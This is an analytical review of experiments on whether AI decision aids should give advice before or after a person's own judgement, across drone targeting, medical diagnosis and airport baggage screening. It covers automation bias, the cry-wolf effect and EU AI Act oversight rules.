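The only one of these experiments to vary when the advice arrived was a virtual-reality drone task, which Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*. Seventeen people watched dimly lit ground pass beneath a simulated drone. When an object came into view, a targeting marker appeared over it for two and a half seconds, and the participant had to press a button for "target" or "non-target" before it vanished. The marker turned red if the aid classified the object as a target and blue if it didn't. Participants completed three blocks of 50 objects with each of two aids:

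| | Instant aid | Delayed aid |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the colour appeared | None | 0.9 to 1.6 seconds |
| Aid's accuracy | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy when the aid was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the aid was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

People made fewer mistakes with the delayed aid even when it was wrong. Baker and colleagues argued that instant advice produced "blind compliance", while a delay gave people time to form their own view. But the delayed aid was also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and accuracy. Higher accuracy might be expected to make people trust the delayed aid more, and so do worse when it was wrong. They did better, which is weak evidence in favour of delay.

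"Blind compliance" is also too strong a term. It would have made participants wrong every time the aid was wrong, but they were right in half of those cases. The paper reports no unaided condition, so it's unclear how far the wrong advice lowered their accuracy.

Overall accuracy, calculated from the table, was about 79% with the instant aid and 87% with the delayed one. If the delayed aid had been right only 78% of the time and people had responded to it in the same way, they would have scored about 84%. So more than a third of the advantage comes from the delayed aid being right more often. The rest could be due to the delay, to how people treated a more reliable aid, or to both.

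The delay also changed how people could use the advice. Nobody recorded a provisional decision, and participants were told to answer quickly, so some may have answered unaided by pressing the button before the colour appeared. A colour that appeared after 1.6 seconds stayed for only 0.4 seconds, because the marker turned white at two seconds to warn that time was running out. The paper's methods also describe the conditions inconsistently, with every block equally dark in one place and blocks alternating between low and high workload in another.

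Baker and colleagues report much larger differences for simulated teams of eight, which scored 74% when the instant aid was wrong and 100% when the delayed aid was wrong. They formed these teams by combining the answers of the same 17 people in every possible grouping, so the millions of simulated decisions add no new evidence about how individuals respond to timing.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

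Suppose analysts search each overhead scene for a minute and mark the targets. In every condition, the image disappears briefly after 30 seconds, so everyone gets a second look. The experiment independently varies whether the aid's cues are visible from the start or only after the pause, and whether analysts use the pause to mark the targets found so far or to press a key unrelated to the task.

| During the pause | Cues from the start | Cues after the pause |
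|---|---|---|
| Unrelated keypress | Concurrent advice | Inspect-first, no provisional decision |
| Analyst marks targets | Commitment after advice | Inspect-first, provisional decision |

Comparing the two cells in the top row shows the effect of timing alone, since nobody in that row commits to anything early. The cues arrive at the same moment in both cells of the right-hand column, so comparing those shows the effect of commitment alone. The bottom-left cell resembles what Humr and Canan studied, except that analysts would mark their own targets instead of agreeing or disagreeing with the aid. In radiology, *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared assistance from the start with assistance after a provisional decision, so both timing and commitment changed.

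To test the effect of the aid's accuracy, two groups would work through all four arrangements, one with an aid that was right on 90% of objects and the other with an aid that was right on 75%. Each group would know its aid's true accuracy. Both groups would see a shared set of wrong verdicts, to show whether people resist the same mistake less when they trust the aid more. Everyone would also judge some scenes without help, as a baseline. The scenes and wrong verdicts would rotate between arrangements so that no result depended on a few unusually difficult objects.

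Overhead images are useful here because a single scene provides many decisions. With 14 objects in each scene, the 90% accurate aid would give about 20 wrong verdicts over 15 scenes, in a quarter of an hour. Suppose people correctly judge 50% of the objects the aid gets wrong under one arrangement and 60% under another, and this difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A study would then need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat more if mistakes within a scene tend to occur together. See and colleagues and Setter and colleagues each tested 12 people. With that number, the same design could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 20 points or more.

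## Why do studies in medicine and other fields disagree?

Several experiments outside security have compared earlier advice with later advice, and they favour different orders. Doctors reading heart traces did far better with early advice. Radiologists reading X-rays of dogs did about equally well in both orders. In another experiment, physicians diagnosed best when the advice came last. Part of the conflict comes from differences in how much more accurate the aid was than the people using it, and part from the names researchers gave to their conditions.

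### What "AI first" means

In radiology, *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* distinguishes three ways of using software. A "second reader" shows its results after the radiologist has read the images, which is inspect-first. A "concurrent reader" shows them during the reading. A "first reader" picks out candidates, and the radiologist judges only those. This differs from advice-first as this report uses the term, because the radiologist doesn't search the rest of the image.

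Most of the medical evidence on early advice is about concurrent advice, which is shown at the same time as the case. For example, *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) calls one of its arrangements "AI-first", but the advice appeared on the same page as the case.

In double reading for breast screening, two readers examine the same mammogram, one after the other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that final decisions were 80.8% accurate when software read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. This difference isn't evidence against putting the machine first, because the comparison changed the quality of the first opinion but not its timing. The software alone was 74.0% accurate, while the first radiologists were 84.5% accurate.

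Reviews don't settle the question either. In *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung-scan studies, concurrent advice raised radiologists' hit and false-alarm rates, but the comparison was with working unaided. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* lists some systems intended for use as second readers and others that work in either order. Comparing accuracy between such studies would mix the effect of order with differences in software, scans and readers.

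### Experts who rarely changed their minds

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues compared two orders in *Who Goes First?*, using 19 veterinary radiologists and 40 X-rays of dogs. For each image, the radiologists decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The aid gave a percentage for each finding and added a red triangle if the figure was 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the advice alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional decisions on all the findings, then saw the advice and could revise their decisions.

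The concurrent group's final decisions matched the aid on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for the inspect-first group. The concurrent group reported 71% of the findings the aid had flagged, and the inspect-first group reported 65%. Accuracy was 91% in the concurrent group and 90% in the inspect-first group, while the aid alone scored 94%. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

Since 7% of the findings were present, a radiologist who reported nothing would have been 93% accurate. The average hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 2.4 for the concurrent group, 2.3 for the inspect-first group and 2.5 for the aid.

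The inspect-first group hardly used the advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional decisions, and their switch rate was about 5%. This may also be why the extra step took no extra time.

The concurrent group has no switch rate to compare with this, but *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to estimate acceptance from a group that worked without advice:

acceptance = (agreement with advice − agreement without it) / (1 − agreement without it)

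We can use the provisional decisions in the dog study in place of the unaided group. They matched the aid about 88.4% of the time, so acceptance with concurrent advice was roughly (0.910 − 0.884) / 0.116, or 22%. The published percentages are rounded and the groups were small, so the true figure could easily be 15% or 30%, but both are well above 5%.

The red triangles provide more direct evidence of anchoring. The aid marked findings it rated at 60–65% with a triangle but not those at 55–59%, though its evidence for them was nearly the same. In the concurrent group, radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the 60% cutoff and 48% of those just above it. In the inspect-first group, they reported 25% and 40%, even though the triangles had prompted few changes. The findings above the cutoff were therefore probably easier to see, so the 13-point difference between the two increases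 is a better estimate of the triangle's effect than the concurrent group's full 28-point increase.

Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at the findings on which they expected experts to agree most:

| | Concurrent advice | Inspect-first |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the aid was right | 96% | 94% |
| Right when the aid was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Concurrent advice seems to have increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, as expected from anchoring. Kokje and colleagues found the reverse in a face-matching experiment when advice appeared only if the person and the aid disagreed. At the rates in this table, concurrent advice performs better whenever the aid is right more than about two-thirds of the time.

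Confidence may explain why the experts switched so rarely. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between an AI system and 27 people who had already answered. Each step up a five-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58, after adjusting for which answers were right. The odds at the top of the scale would therefore be about a ninth of those at the bottom (0.58⁴). A specialist who has just worked through an image is likely to have confidence near the top of the scale.

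### When early advice raised accuracy

*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television game show. Two contestants talk, then each secretly chooses to split the prize or steal it. Participants watched 20 of these conversations and estimated the chance that a particular contestant would steal. An algorithm had flagged four clips as very likely or very unlikely to end in stealing, and three of the four flags were right. Participants didn't know how accurate the flags were. One group of 202 people saw each flag before the clip, 191 saw it afterwards, and 204 saw no flags.

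| | No flags | Flag before clip | Flag after clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct predictions, "very unlikely" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct predictions, "very likely" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |

Averaged over both kinds of clip, people were right 52% of the time without flags, 64% with early flags and 55% with late ones. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied the flags. Early flags closed about half of the gap between people and the algorithm, and late flags closed about an eighth.

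Serra-Garcia and Gneezy didn't have the late-flag group record a provisional decision. They only asked them to think about their answer before moving to the next screen, where the flag appeared. So recording a decision can't explain why the group gave the flag so little weight. The clip was no longer on the screen when the flag appeared, so they couldn't check the flag against the contestant's face or voice, as the early-flag group could. That may be why they gave it little weight. The extra screen itself can't be the cause, because some of the control group also answered on a separate screen and it made no difference to them.

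Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also list 13 earlier studies of algorithmic advice. The advice affected people's decisions in all nine studies where it came early, and had little or no effect in the four where it came late. This pattern is weak evidence about timing, because the studies ranged from choosing insurance to inspecting restaurants, and the early and late groups could differ in many other ways.

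*It Depends on the Timing* (2023) found that teams developing a product made better decisions when a chatbot joined in during the first half of the task. But the chatbot gave the teams facts they needed, not a verdict on something they could inspect for themselves.

The largest advantage for early advice comes from a study of electrocardiograms. Cabitza and colleagues asked 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists to diagnose 20 electrocardiograms with a simulated aid that was right on 70% of them. Among readers who gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice, residents improved from 45% to 63% correct after seeing it, and specialists from 66% to 68%. In a different group, who saw the advice from the start, residents scored 83% and specialists 82%.

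The residents' result is hard to believe. If they and the aid made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 1 − 0.55 × 0.30 = 83.5% of the traces. To score 83%, residents would have had to choose correctly almost every time they and the aid differed. A suggested diagnosis might have helped them notice something that neither had found alone. Or the concurrent group may have been better at reading traces. Cabitza and colleagues balanced the groups for expertise, but nobody measured how well that group did without advice.

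Their other experiment avoids this problem, because the same 12 radiologists worked in both orders. They diagnosed 240 knee scans with an aid that was right 80% of the time, about as often as they were. Concurrent advice was more accurate overall. But half of the scans in each order also came with a heat map showing which regions had influenced the aid. Averaging the published figures over the 12 radiologists shows where the difference arose:

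| | Concurrent advice | Inspect-first |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 84% | 85% |
| Verdict with heat map | 85% | 78% |

Early advice had no advantage without the heat maps. When the maps were shown, radiologists who inspected first did slightly worse than the 80% they scored unaided. Cabitza and colleagues found that once radiologists had given their own answer, the maps made them more willing to accept the aid's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

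A randomised trial with written case descriptions found a smaller difference. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 clinicians with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the model's analysis before giving their own scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. The final scores of the two groups differed by 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The trial had too few clinicians to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 10 points.

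For decisions about the final diagnosis and what to do next, the clinicians who saw the model's analysis first did score significantly higher, by 8.9 points. But the model's advice was less independent when clinicians answered first, because its input included what they had written. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses then appeared in its output in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. A second opinion is less useful if it repeats the first, but screening software that analyses only the image doesn't have this flaw.

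### When later advice did better

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud. They received advice together with the clinical information, after a first diagnosis, or not at all. Diagnoses were best when the advice came after a first diagnosis and worst with no advice.

The recordings suggest this was because physicians who diagnosed first worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the aid's reasoning. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they benefited more when good advice contradicted them. In the dog study, by contrast, the advice had almost no influence once participants had recorded a first answer. Explaining themselves aloud may have made the physicians more willing to reconsider, but the experiment couldn't test this because they all did it.

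The best order can vary with the difficulty of the case, even for the same experts. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 rehabilitation doctors diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, both with advice from the start and with advice shown only after they had made their own decision. Deciding first helped with cases of medium difficulty but could make performance worse on hard ones. The proposed reason is that contradicting experts after they have committed to an answer threatens their professional identity. Showing advice from the start provoked less resistance but risked automation bias on easier cases.

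Other researchers have designed interfaces to make people think before they use advice, an approach known as cognitive forcing. Some interfaces show the advice only on request, and others make people wait while a deliberately slow program loads. Fogliato and colleagues report that *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to answer first. They also report that such interfaces improved performance but took more time and made people less willing to work with the aid. There was a hint of similar dislike in the dog study, where radiologists called the advice useful on 36% of images when they saw it from the start, but on only 17% when they had to answer first.

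Some experiments with lay participants have found little or no benefit from answering first. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen, in which answering first improved accuracy marginally, and an earlier one of their own in a similar setting, in which the order made no detectable difference.

### What could explain the conflict?

Suppose people follow the aid on a share p of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and otherwise rely on themselves. If h is their own accuracy and a is the aid's, then

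accuracy = h + p(a − h)

Showing the advice earlier may raise p, but this improves accuracy only in proportion to the gap a − h.

The table lists the comparisons, and a dash marks a missing figure. "Earlier" means concurrent advice, or advice seen before the person's own analysis, except in the game-show study, which was advice-first. The last two columns give the results for each order. The aid's error rate is 100% minus its accuracy.

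| Study | People | Provisional decision before later advice? | Outcome | Person alone | Aid alone | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabitza and colleagues, knee scans, verdict only | Radiologists | Yes | Diagnoses | 80% | 80% | 84% | 85% |
| Cabitza and colleagues, knee scans, heat map | Radiologists | Yes | Diagnoses | 80% | 80% | 85% | 78% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Veterinary radiologists | Yes | Findings | About 90% | 94% | 91% | 90% |
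| Cabitza and colleagues, heart traces | Specialists | Yes | Diagnoses | 66% | 70% | 82% | 68% |
| Cabitza and colleagues, heart traces | Residents | Yes | Diagnoses | 45% | 70% | 83% | 63% |
| Everett and colleagues | Clinicians | Yes | Graded answers | 75% | 87% | 85% | 82% |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | General public | No | Predictions | 52% | 75% | 64% | 55% |
| *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* | Physicians | Yes | Diagnoses | – | – | Worse | Better |

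Four rows follow the formula well. The gap between the aid and the person was 0 points for the knee scans without heat maps, 4 for the dog X-rays, 12 for the written cases and 23 for the game show. The advantage of earlier advice was −1, 1, 3 and 9 points, respectively. Four results can match the formula by chance, and the heart traces and heat maps do not fit it. The specialists' gap was 4 points, yet their scores differed by 14 points between the two orders.

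The medical experiments all required participants to record a provisional decision when advice came later, so this requirement can't explain why their results differ. Late advice can also lose influence when no provisional decision is recorded, as it did in the game-show experiment.

Expertise doesn't neatly explain the disagreement either, since specialists appear on both sides. It may matter mainly because it changes the gap between a reader's own accuracy and the aid's. When the advice on heart traces came later, residents gained 18 of the 25 points they could have gained by copying the aid, and specialists gained 2 of 4. Residents therefore closed 72% of their gap and specialists 50%, so the specialists were less resistant to the advice than their 2-point gain suggests.

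We can learn little from the aid's error rate unless we compare it with the person's. The aid for reading heart traces was wrong far more often than the one for dog X-rays, yet early advice had a much larger advantage with the heart traces.

The formula fails when people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows the aid mainly when it is right can benefit even if it is no more accurate than they are, as the knee-scan radiologists did when shown only its verdicts. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, later advice also had the advantage because people chose better when to follow it. So the order can improve decisions either by making people follow a superior aid more often or by making them choose better when to follow it. Early advice seems to make people follow the aid more often fairly reliably. Later advice has improved their choices in some experiments, but it's unclear what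 conditions this requires. The heat maps suggest that showing the aid's reasons isn't enough.

### What could carry over to screening?

People who have already reached a view often give later advice little weight, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to security screening. The luggage comparison by McCarley and colleagues doesn't rule that out, because it didn't isolate the effect of deciding first.

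The accuracy figures apply less well to checkpoints, where targets are rare, so we have to apply the formula above separately to hits and false alarms. Suppose a screener has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the aid's rates are 90% and 15%. If showing the advice earlier made the screener follow it on an extra 20% of bags, both of the screener's rates would rise by 2 points. In 10,000 bags with 100 threats, that would mean 2 more threats found and 198 more needless searches. Overall accuracy would fall, though an airport might still accept the trade-off.

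In the breast-screening study, for example, with cancer in 0.6% of women, an estimated 208 per 1,000 were called back for further tests when software read first and 168 when a radiologist did. The extra 40 came from a difference of only about 4 percentage points in the false-alarm rate.

It is much harder to judge whether early advice makes people miss rare targets that the aid has also missed. The dog study comes closest to testing this, and radiologists in both groups reported about the same share of the findings the aid had not flagged (7% and 8%). But the aid had missed only about 16 findings that were actually present. The radiologists also had a list of 33 findings to consider on every image, whereas a screener who sees "no target" can stop searching.

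Screeners also have much less time. The radiologists spent about three minutes on each dog, and the clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each case. Screeners with six seconds have little chance to study an aid's reasoning, so they may not make the careful comparison that helped physicians who diagnosed first.

People who choose an answer before seeing the recommendation may instead keep that answer even when it is wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an experiment on medical emergencies in which people answered against a countdown clock and had usually chosen an answer before the recommendation appeared. When that answer was wrong and the recommendation was right, they corrected it 15 times and kept it 51 times. When the answer was right and the recommendation was wrong, they kept it 29 times and gave it up twice. They switched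 more often when the recommendation was right, but they usually kept their first answer either way. The experiment didn't compare this with showing the recommendation from the start.

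## Which order do checkpoints use now, and what goes wrong?

At airport checkpoints, explosives-detection software either shows its alarm together with the X-ray image or sends the bag to further search whatever the screener thinks. Neither procedure has the screener inspect the image first and then see the software's advice. In experiments, professional screeners have dismissed many correct alarms and sometimes missed most of the explosives that the software also missed. None of these experiments compared showing the advice first with having the screener inspect the image first.

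### How the alarm reaches the screener

An explosives detection system for cabin baggage analyses the X-ray image and puts a red frame around any area that might contain explosives. Systems that meet the European C2 standard detect 75–90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6–20% of bags, according to *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports use the alarms in two ways.

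With on-screen alarm resolution:

1. The image appears, with a red frame if the software suspects an explosive.
2. The screener inspects the whole image and judges whether the alarm is right.
3. The screener clears the bag or sends it for further inspection, known as secondary search.

With an automated decision:

1. Every bag that raises an alarm goes to secondary search.
2. The screener still inspects the images for guns and knives, and for explosives the software has missed.

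On-screen alarm resolution is therefore a form of concurrent advice. With an automated decision, the machine's judgement comes first, and the screener can't overrule an alarm by looking at the image. The officer doing the secondary search starts from the alarm, which resembles the advice-first order, but examines the bag itself. In both procedures, a missing frame is also advice, because it means the software found no explosive, though the bag could still contain a gun or knife.

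Most countries use automated decisions, while others use on-screen resolution to limit searches, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for security screening. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, automated decisions would send 2,000 of every 10,000 harmless bags to secondary search, which CASRA considers impractical. At 5%, they would send 500, which computer simulations suggest checkpoints could handle without extra staff.

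Better software has also changed what screeners have to inspect. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/187* required passengers to take large electrical items out of their bags unless the explosives detection met standard C2 or higher. Leaving these items in speeds up the queue but makes the images harder to read.

### Dismissed alarms

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger tested whether screeners could cope with these harder images. They recruited 100 professionals at an international airport and analysed data from 98. One group inspected electronics outside the bag without an aid, a second did the same with an aid, and a third used the aid with electronics left inside. Everyone had up to 15 seconds for each of 384 images, 16 of which contained an explosive. The aid marked 12 of those 16 and raised 34 false alarms. The screeners knew its hit and false-alarm rates, and its frames always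 appeared with the image.

The first two rows of this table give the published results for the groups with the aid. The rest are calculated from the published rates. The rows for an automated decision assume that screeners would treat bags without an alarm the same way as before.

| | Electronics outside the bag | Electronics inside the bag |
|---|---|---|
| Marked explosives that screeners rejected | 58% | 46% |
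| Unmarked explosives that screeners rejected | 40% | 18% |
| All explosives sent to search, on-screen resolution | 54% | 39% |
| All explosives sent to search, automated decision | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless images sent to search, on-screen resolution | 9% | 4% |
| Harmless images sent to search, automated decision | 18% | 13% |

The software alone would have sent 75% of the explosives to secondary search. The screeners did much worse because they dismissed 42% or 54% of its correct alarms. This under-reliance probably arose because only 12 of the software's 46 alarms were correct. When false alarms lead people to ignore correct ones, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect.

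The screeners were selective about which alarms they ignored, though. They called for a search on only 13% of the falsely marked images when electronics were outside the bag, and 8% when electronics were inside. Compared with an automated decision, their judgement avoided about 9 needless searches per 100 harmless images but let through many more explosives.

Part of the difference between the two groups came from how readily they rejected any image. With electronics inside the bag, screeners rejected fewer explosives but also fewer harmless images. The rates in the table give a d′ of about 1.4 with electronics outside and 1.5 with them inside, but the corrected measure, dₐ, falls from about 0.94 to 0.79. So screeners who saw bags with electronics inside may have been only slightly worse at telling explosives from harmless items, but much more reluctant to send a bag to search.

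Huegli and colleagues attribute the misses on unmarked explosives to over-reliance. The evidence for this is weaker, because each screener saw only four such images. Screeners with the aid found 54% of explosives and those without it found fewer, so the unaided group missed more than 46%. The 60% miss rate on the four unmarked images may only mean that those images were difficult. To show over-reliance, Huegli and colleagues needed to compare these misses with the unaided group's results on the same images, which they did not do. They also had no unaided group for electronics inside the bag, where the miss rate reached 82%.

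### How often an alarm has to be right

CASRA summarises an earlier experiment in which the same three researchers varied the quality of the aid. Screeners again saw the red frames at the same time as the image.

| Aid's hit rate | Aid's false-alarm rate | Alarms that were right | Alarms after which screeners rejected the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

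The last two columns match closely, so the screeners' willingness to act on an alarm seems to have depended on how often alarms were right, not on how many explosives the aid detected. With the first aid, they dismissed about half of the correct alarms on the explosives hardest to recognise.

At a real checkpoint, only 1–2% of images contain an explosive, even counting simulated ones, so only 4–8% of the first detection aid's alarms would be right, a much smaller share than in the experiment. If screeners still acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were right, they would dismiss more than nine in ten. This extrapolates well beyond the experiment, and screeners would probably still recognise some explosives themselves, but it suggests that the laboratory results may understate the problem.

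If fewer than half of a system's alarms are right, CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every alarmed bag to secondary search. This would apply to almost any system. If 1.5% of images contain explosives, a system with an 80% hit rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.2% or less for at least half of its alarms to be right. CASRA expected computed-tomography systems to get their false-alarm rates below 5%.

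*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared automated decision, on-screen resolution and no aid. Detection was better with an automated decision than with either alternative, but there were slightly more false alarms. Screeners with less than a year's experience gained substantially from the aid. The comparison changes who makes the final decision on an alarm, so it can't show whether screeners would use the same alarms better if they saw the image first.

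Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, is also an author of this study, of both experiments by Huegli's team described so far, and of the next two. The findings are consistent, but they would be more convincing if an unconnected group replicated them.

### A frame in the wrong place

An explosives alarm can also distract the screener from a different weapon. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested this with professional screeners at one airport. The final sample was 99, though the paper gives the number of screeners as both 112 and 115.

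All three groups had an explosives aid that correctly marked 48 of 64 bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms. In one group, all the wrong alarms were on harmless bags. In another, they were all on bags that contained a gun or knife, which are called miscues. In the third group, half were of each kind. Screeners found the largest share of knives when there were no miscues, and that share varied by about 8 percentage points across the groups. The effect on guns, which are easier to recognise, was less clear.

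The results can't be explained entirely by screeners ending their search after checking the frame. The miscue group saw misplaced frames on half of the bags with knives, and the mixed group on only a quarter. If the frames had done harm only on those bags, the mixed group's detection rate should have fallen about half as much, yet the two groups did about equally badly. Response times didn't differ between the groups either, though the published averages combine bags with and without miscues.

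Huegli and colleagues suggest that consistent errors are easier to adapt to. In the miscue group, every bag that set off a false explosives alarm contained another weapon, so screeners had a reason to keep looking. In the mixed group, such a bag might contain another weapon or no weapon.

The experiment's scoring may also make the miscues look more dangerous than they were. Screeners had to click on the object they thought was prohibited before rejecting a bag, and a knife counted as found only if they clicked on the knife. If a screener rejected a bag containing a knife because of the misplaced frame, it counted as a miss. At a checkpoint, that bag would go to secondary search, where an officer might find the knife. For the same reason, an automated decision could limit the damage from miscues.

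The bombs in this experiment were much easier to recognise than those in the 2022 one. All three groups found 90–93% of them, compared with the aid's 75%, and screeners detected most of the bombs the aid missed. So on-screen alarm resolution doesn't always make screeners less effective than their software. They ignore correct alarms and miss unmarked explosives mainly when they can't tell what the image shows.

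That also limits what a change in order could achieve. Inspecting first might reduce the harm from misplaced frames, but it would not make an unfamiliar explosive easier to recognise. Screeners might also become attached to their first decision and dismiss even more correct alarms. Neither experiment tested these effects.

### Do professionals need the aid less?

Chavaillaz and colleagues compared professional screeners with students, using the aid that participants could switch on and off. They analyzed data from 30 professionals and 30 students, and half of each group had the aid. The hit and false-alarm rates below are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average d′ and criterion.

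| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners with aid | Students, no aid | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Criterion | +0.43 | +0.17 | +0.63 | +0.30 |
| Hit rate | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| False-alarm rate | 6% | 9% | 11% | 15% |

The aid improved the students' d′ but not the professionals'. Chavaillaz and colleagues conclude that novices benefit more, although the difference between the two gains fell just short of statistical significance. A larger benefit for novices would make sense, because the aid could add more to what the students saw for themselves.

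But the aid did affect the professionals. Like the students, they became more willing to say "target", so both groups found more weapons and raised more false alarms. (The paper's discussion gets the direction of this shift wrong.) Because d′ tends to fall when screeners become more willing to say "target", it may hide a small improvement among the professionals. Measured by dₐ, their sensitivity rose from about 1.9 to 2.1, and the students' rose from 0.7 to 1.2.

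The professionals also agreed with the aid more often than the students did. They answered "target" after 76% of its alarms, compared with 58% for students, and "no target" on 96% of the images where it raised no alarm, compared with 88%. This difference could reflect skill rather than trust, which the two groups rated about equally. The aid raised an alarm whenever a weapon was present, so anyone better at finding weapons would agree with more of its correct alarms even without following its advice. Distinguishing skill from reliance on the aid would have required a provisional decision before the advice appeared, and participants made none.

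### Letting the machine clear bags

So far, automated decisions have concerned alarms, but software could also clear bags that raise no alarm, so that nobody looks at their images. Zhou tested this in the simulated subway checkpoint with 21 graduate students and analyzed data from 18 of them. The aid was right 70% of the time for six people, 80% for another six and 90% for the other six. Each person tried a yes/no alarm and a graded alarm, both of which appeared with the image, and a version that hid "Safe" images.

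With the yes/no alarm, people and the aid together did better than the aid alone at every level of aid accuracy, but the gain in d′ shrank from about 70% with the worst aid to 11% with the best. With the graded alarm and the best aid, people's average d′ was 1.87, well below the aid's 2.56. The extra information may have encouraged them to second-guess an aid they should have followed. But each of these averages comes from only six people, and Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, which makes people look better relative to the aid.

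Zhou did not compare accuracy when "Safe" images were hidden, because people then saw a different set of images. Under the study's settings, hiding these images left fewer to inspect but also hid some forbidden items. The best aid left 34 images in 100 to inspect and hid 3 of the 30 forbidden items, while the worst left 42 images and hid 9 forbidden items. Whether people accepted this appeared to depend on the aid's quality. Those with the best aid gave the hidden-image version their highest trust ratings, but those with the worst said in interviews that it was unacceptable.

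Whether a real checkpoint would miss more weapons by hiding the images an aid clears depends on how many of the aid's misses a screener would otherwise catch. Suppose an aid detects 90% of threats, raises false alarms on 10% of harmless bags, and checks 10,000 bags that include 100 threats. The screener would inspect only the 1,080 flagged images, and 10 threats would pass unseen. A screener who inspected every image and caught 18% of those 10, the lowest rate in the 2022 explosives experiment, would find about two. A screener who caught most of them, as in the 2025 experiment, would find six or more.

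### Software for guns and knives in 2026

Explosives detection is well established, but software that finds guns, knives and other weapons is only now reaching checkpoints. The EU already had rules for this software in 2023, when the European Commission (2023) amended them along with the rules for explosives detection. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of European governments, runs tests of such equipment. On 28 July 2026, ECAC (2026) listed two systems at its Standard 1, one from the software company SeeTrue and one from the scanner manufacturer Smiths Detection. Both work with computed-tomography scanners.

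Smiths Detection (2026) announced that its listing "clears the way for alarm-only screening", which suggests that screeners would look only at images with an alarm. Radiologists would call software used this way a first reader. But a listing doesn't authorise this use. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process of security equipment* states that its evaluation is not an approval or certification, and that each country's aviation security authority remains responsible for approval. The list also doesn't show how many checkpoints use the software or what their screeners do with its alarms.

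An independent assessment for the EU was more cautious than the manufacturers. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) reports that automated weapons detection is getting closer, but that a shortage of training data is slowing progress and performance-testing standards need to be clearer. In 2022, CASRA's *News & Newsletter* suggested that combining weapons and explosives detection might eventually let software handle the first inspection of some bags without a human.

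In the US, Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officers using computed-tomography scanners can often clear an item on screen without opening the bag, as TSA (2020) explained when it introduced one at Albany airport. TSA (2023) said the scanners' algorithms and images help officers detect explosives and prohibited items. Testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2023) a few months later still listed better algorithms for guns, knives and grenades among the agency's research projects, along with research on resolving alarms.

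By August 2026, Smiths Detection had announced TSA certification for its prohibited-item software, according to Airport Improvement's *Smiths Detection achieves TSA Level 2AB certification for checkpoint screening* (2026). According to the announcement, the certification meets the agency's most rigorous standard for detecting explosives, so it isn't clear what it shows about detecting guns and knives. Passenger Terminal Today adds that the software flags bags that need an operator's attention. The screener therefore still deals with flagged bags, but it isn't clear from the announcement whether anyone must also inspect the others.

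### Does the law require a particular order?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and can disregard or reverse that output. The article doesn't specify whether overseers should see the output before or after making their own judgement.

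It also doesn't apply directly to airport baggage screening, because the Act leaves aviation security equipment to existing aviation rules. Under Article 102, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes detailed rules on approving and using security equipment that contains AI. The Act doesn't cover military systems at all.

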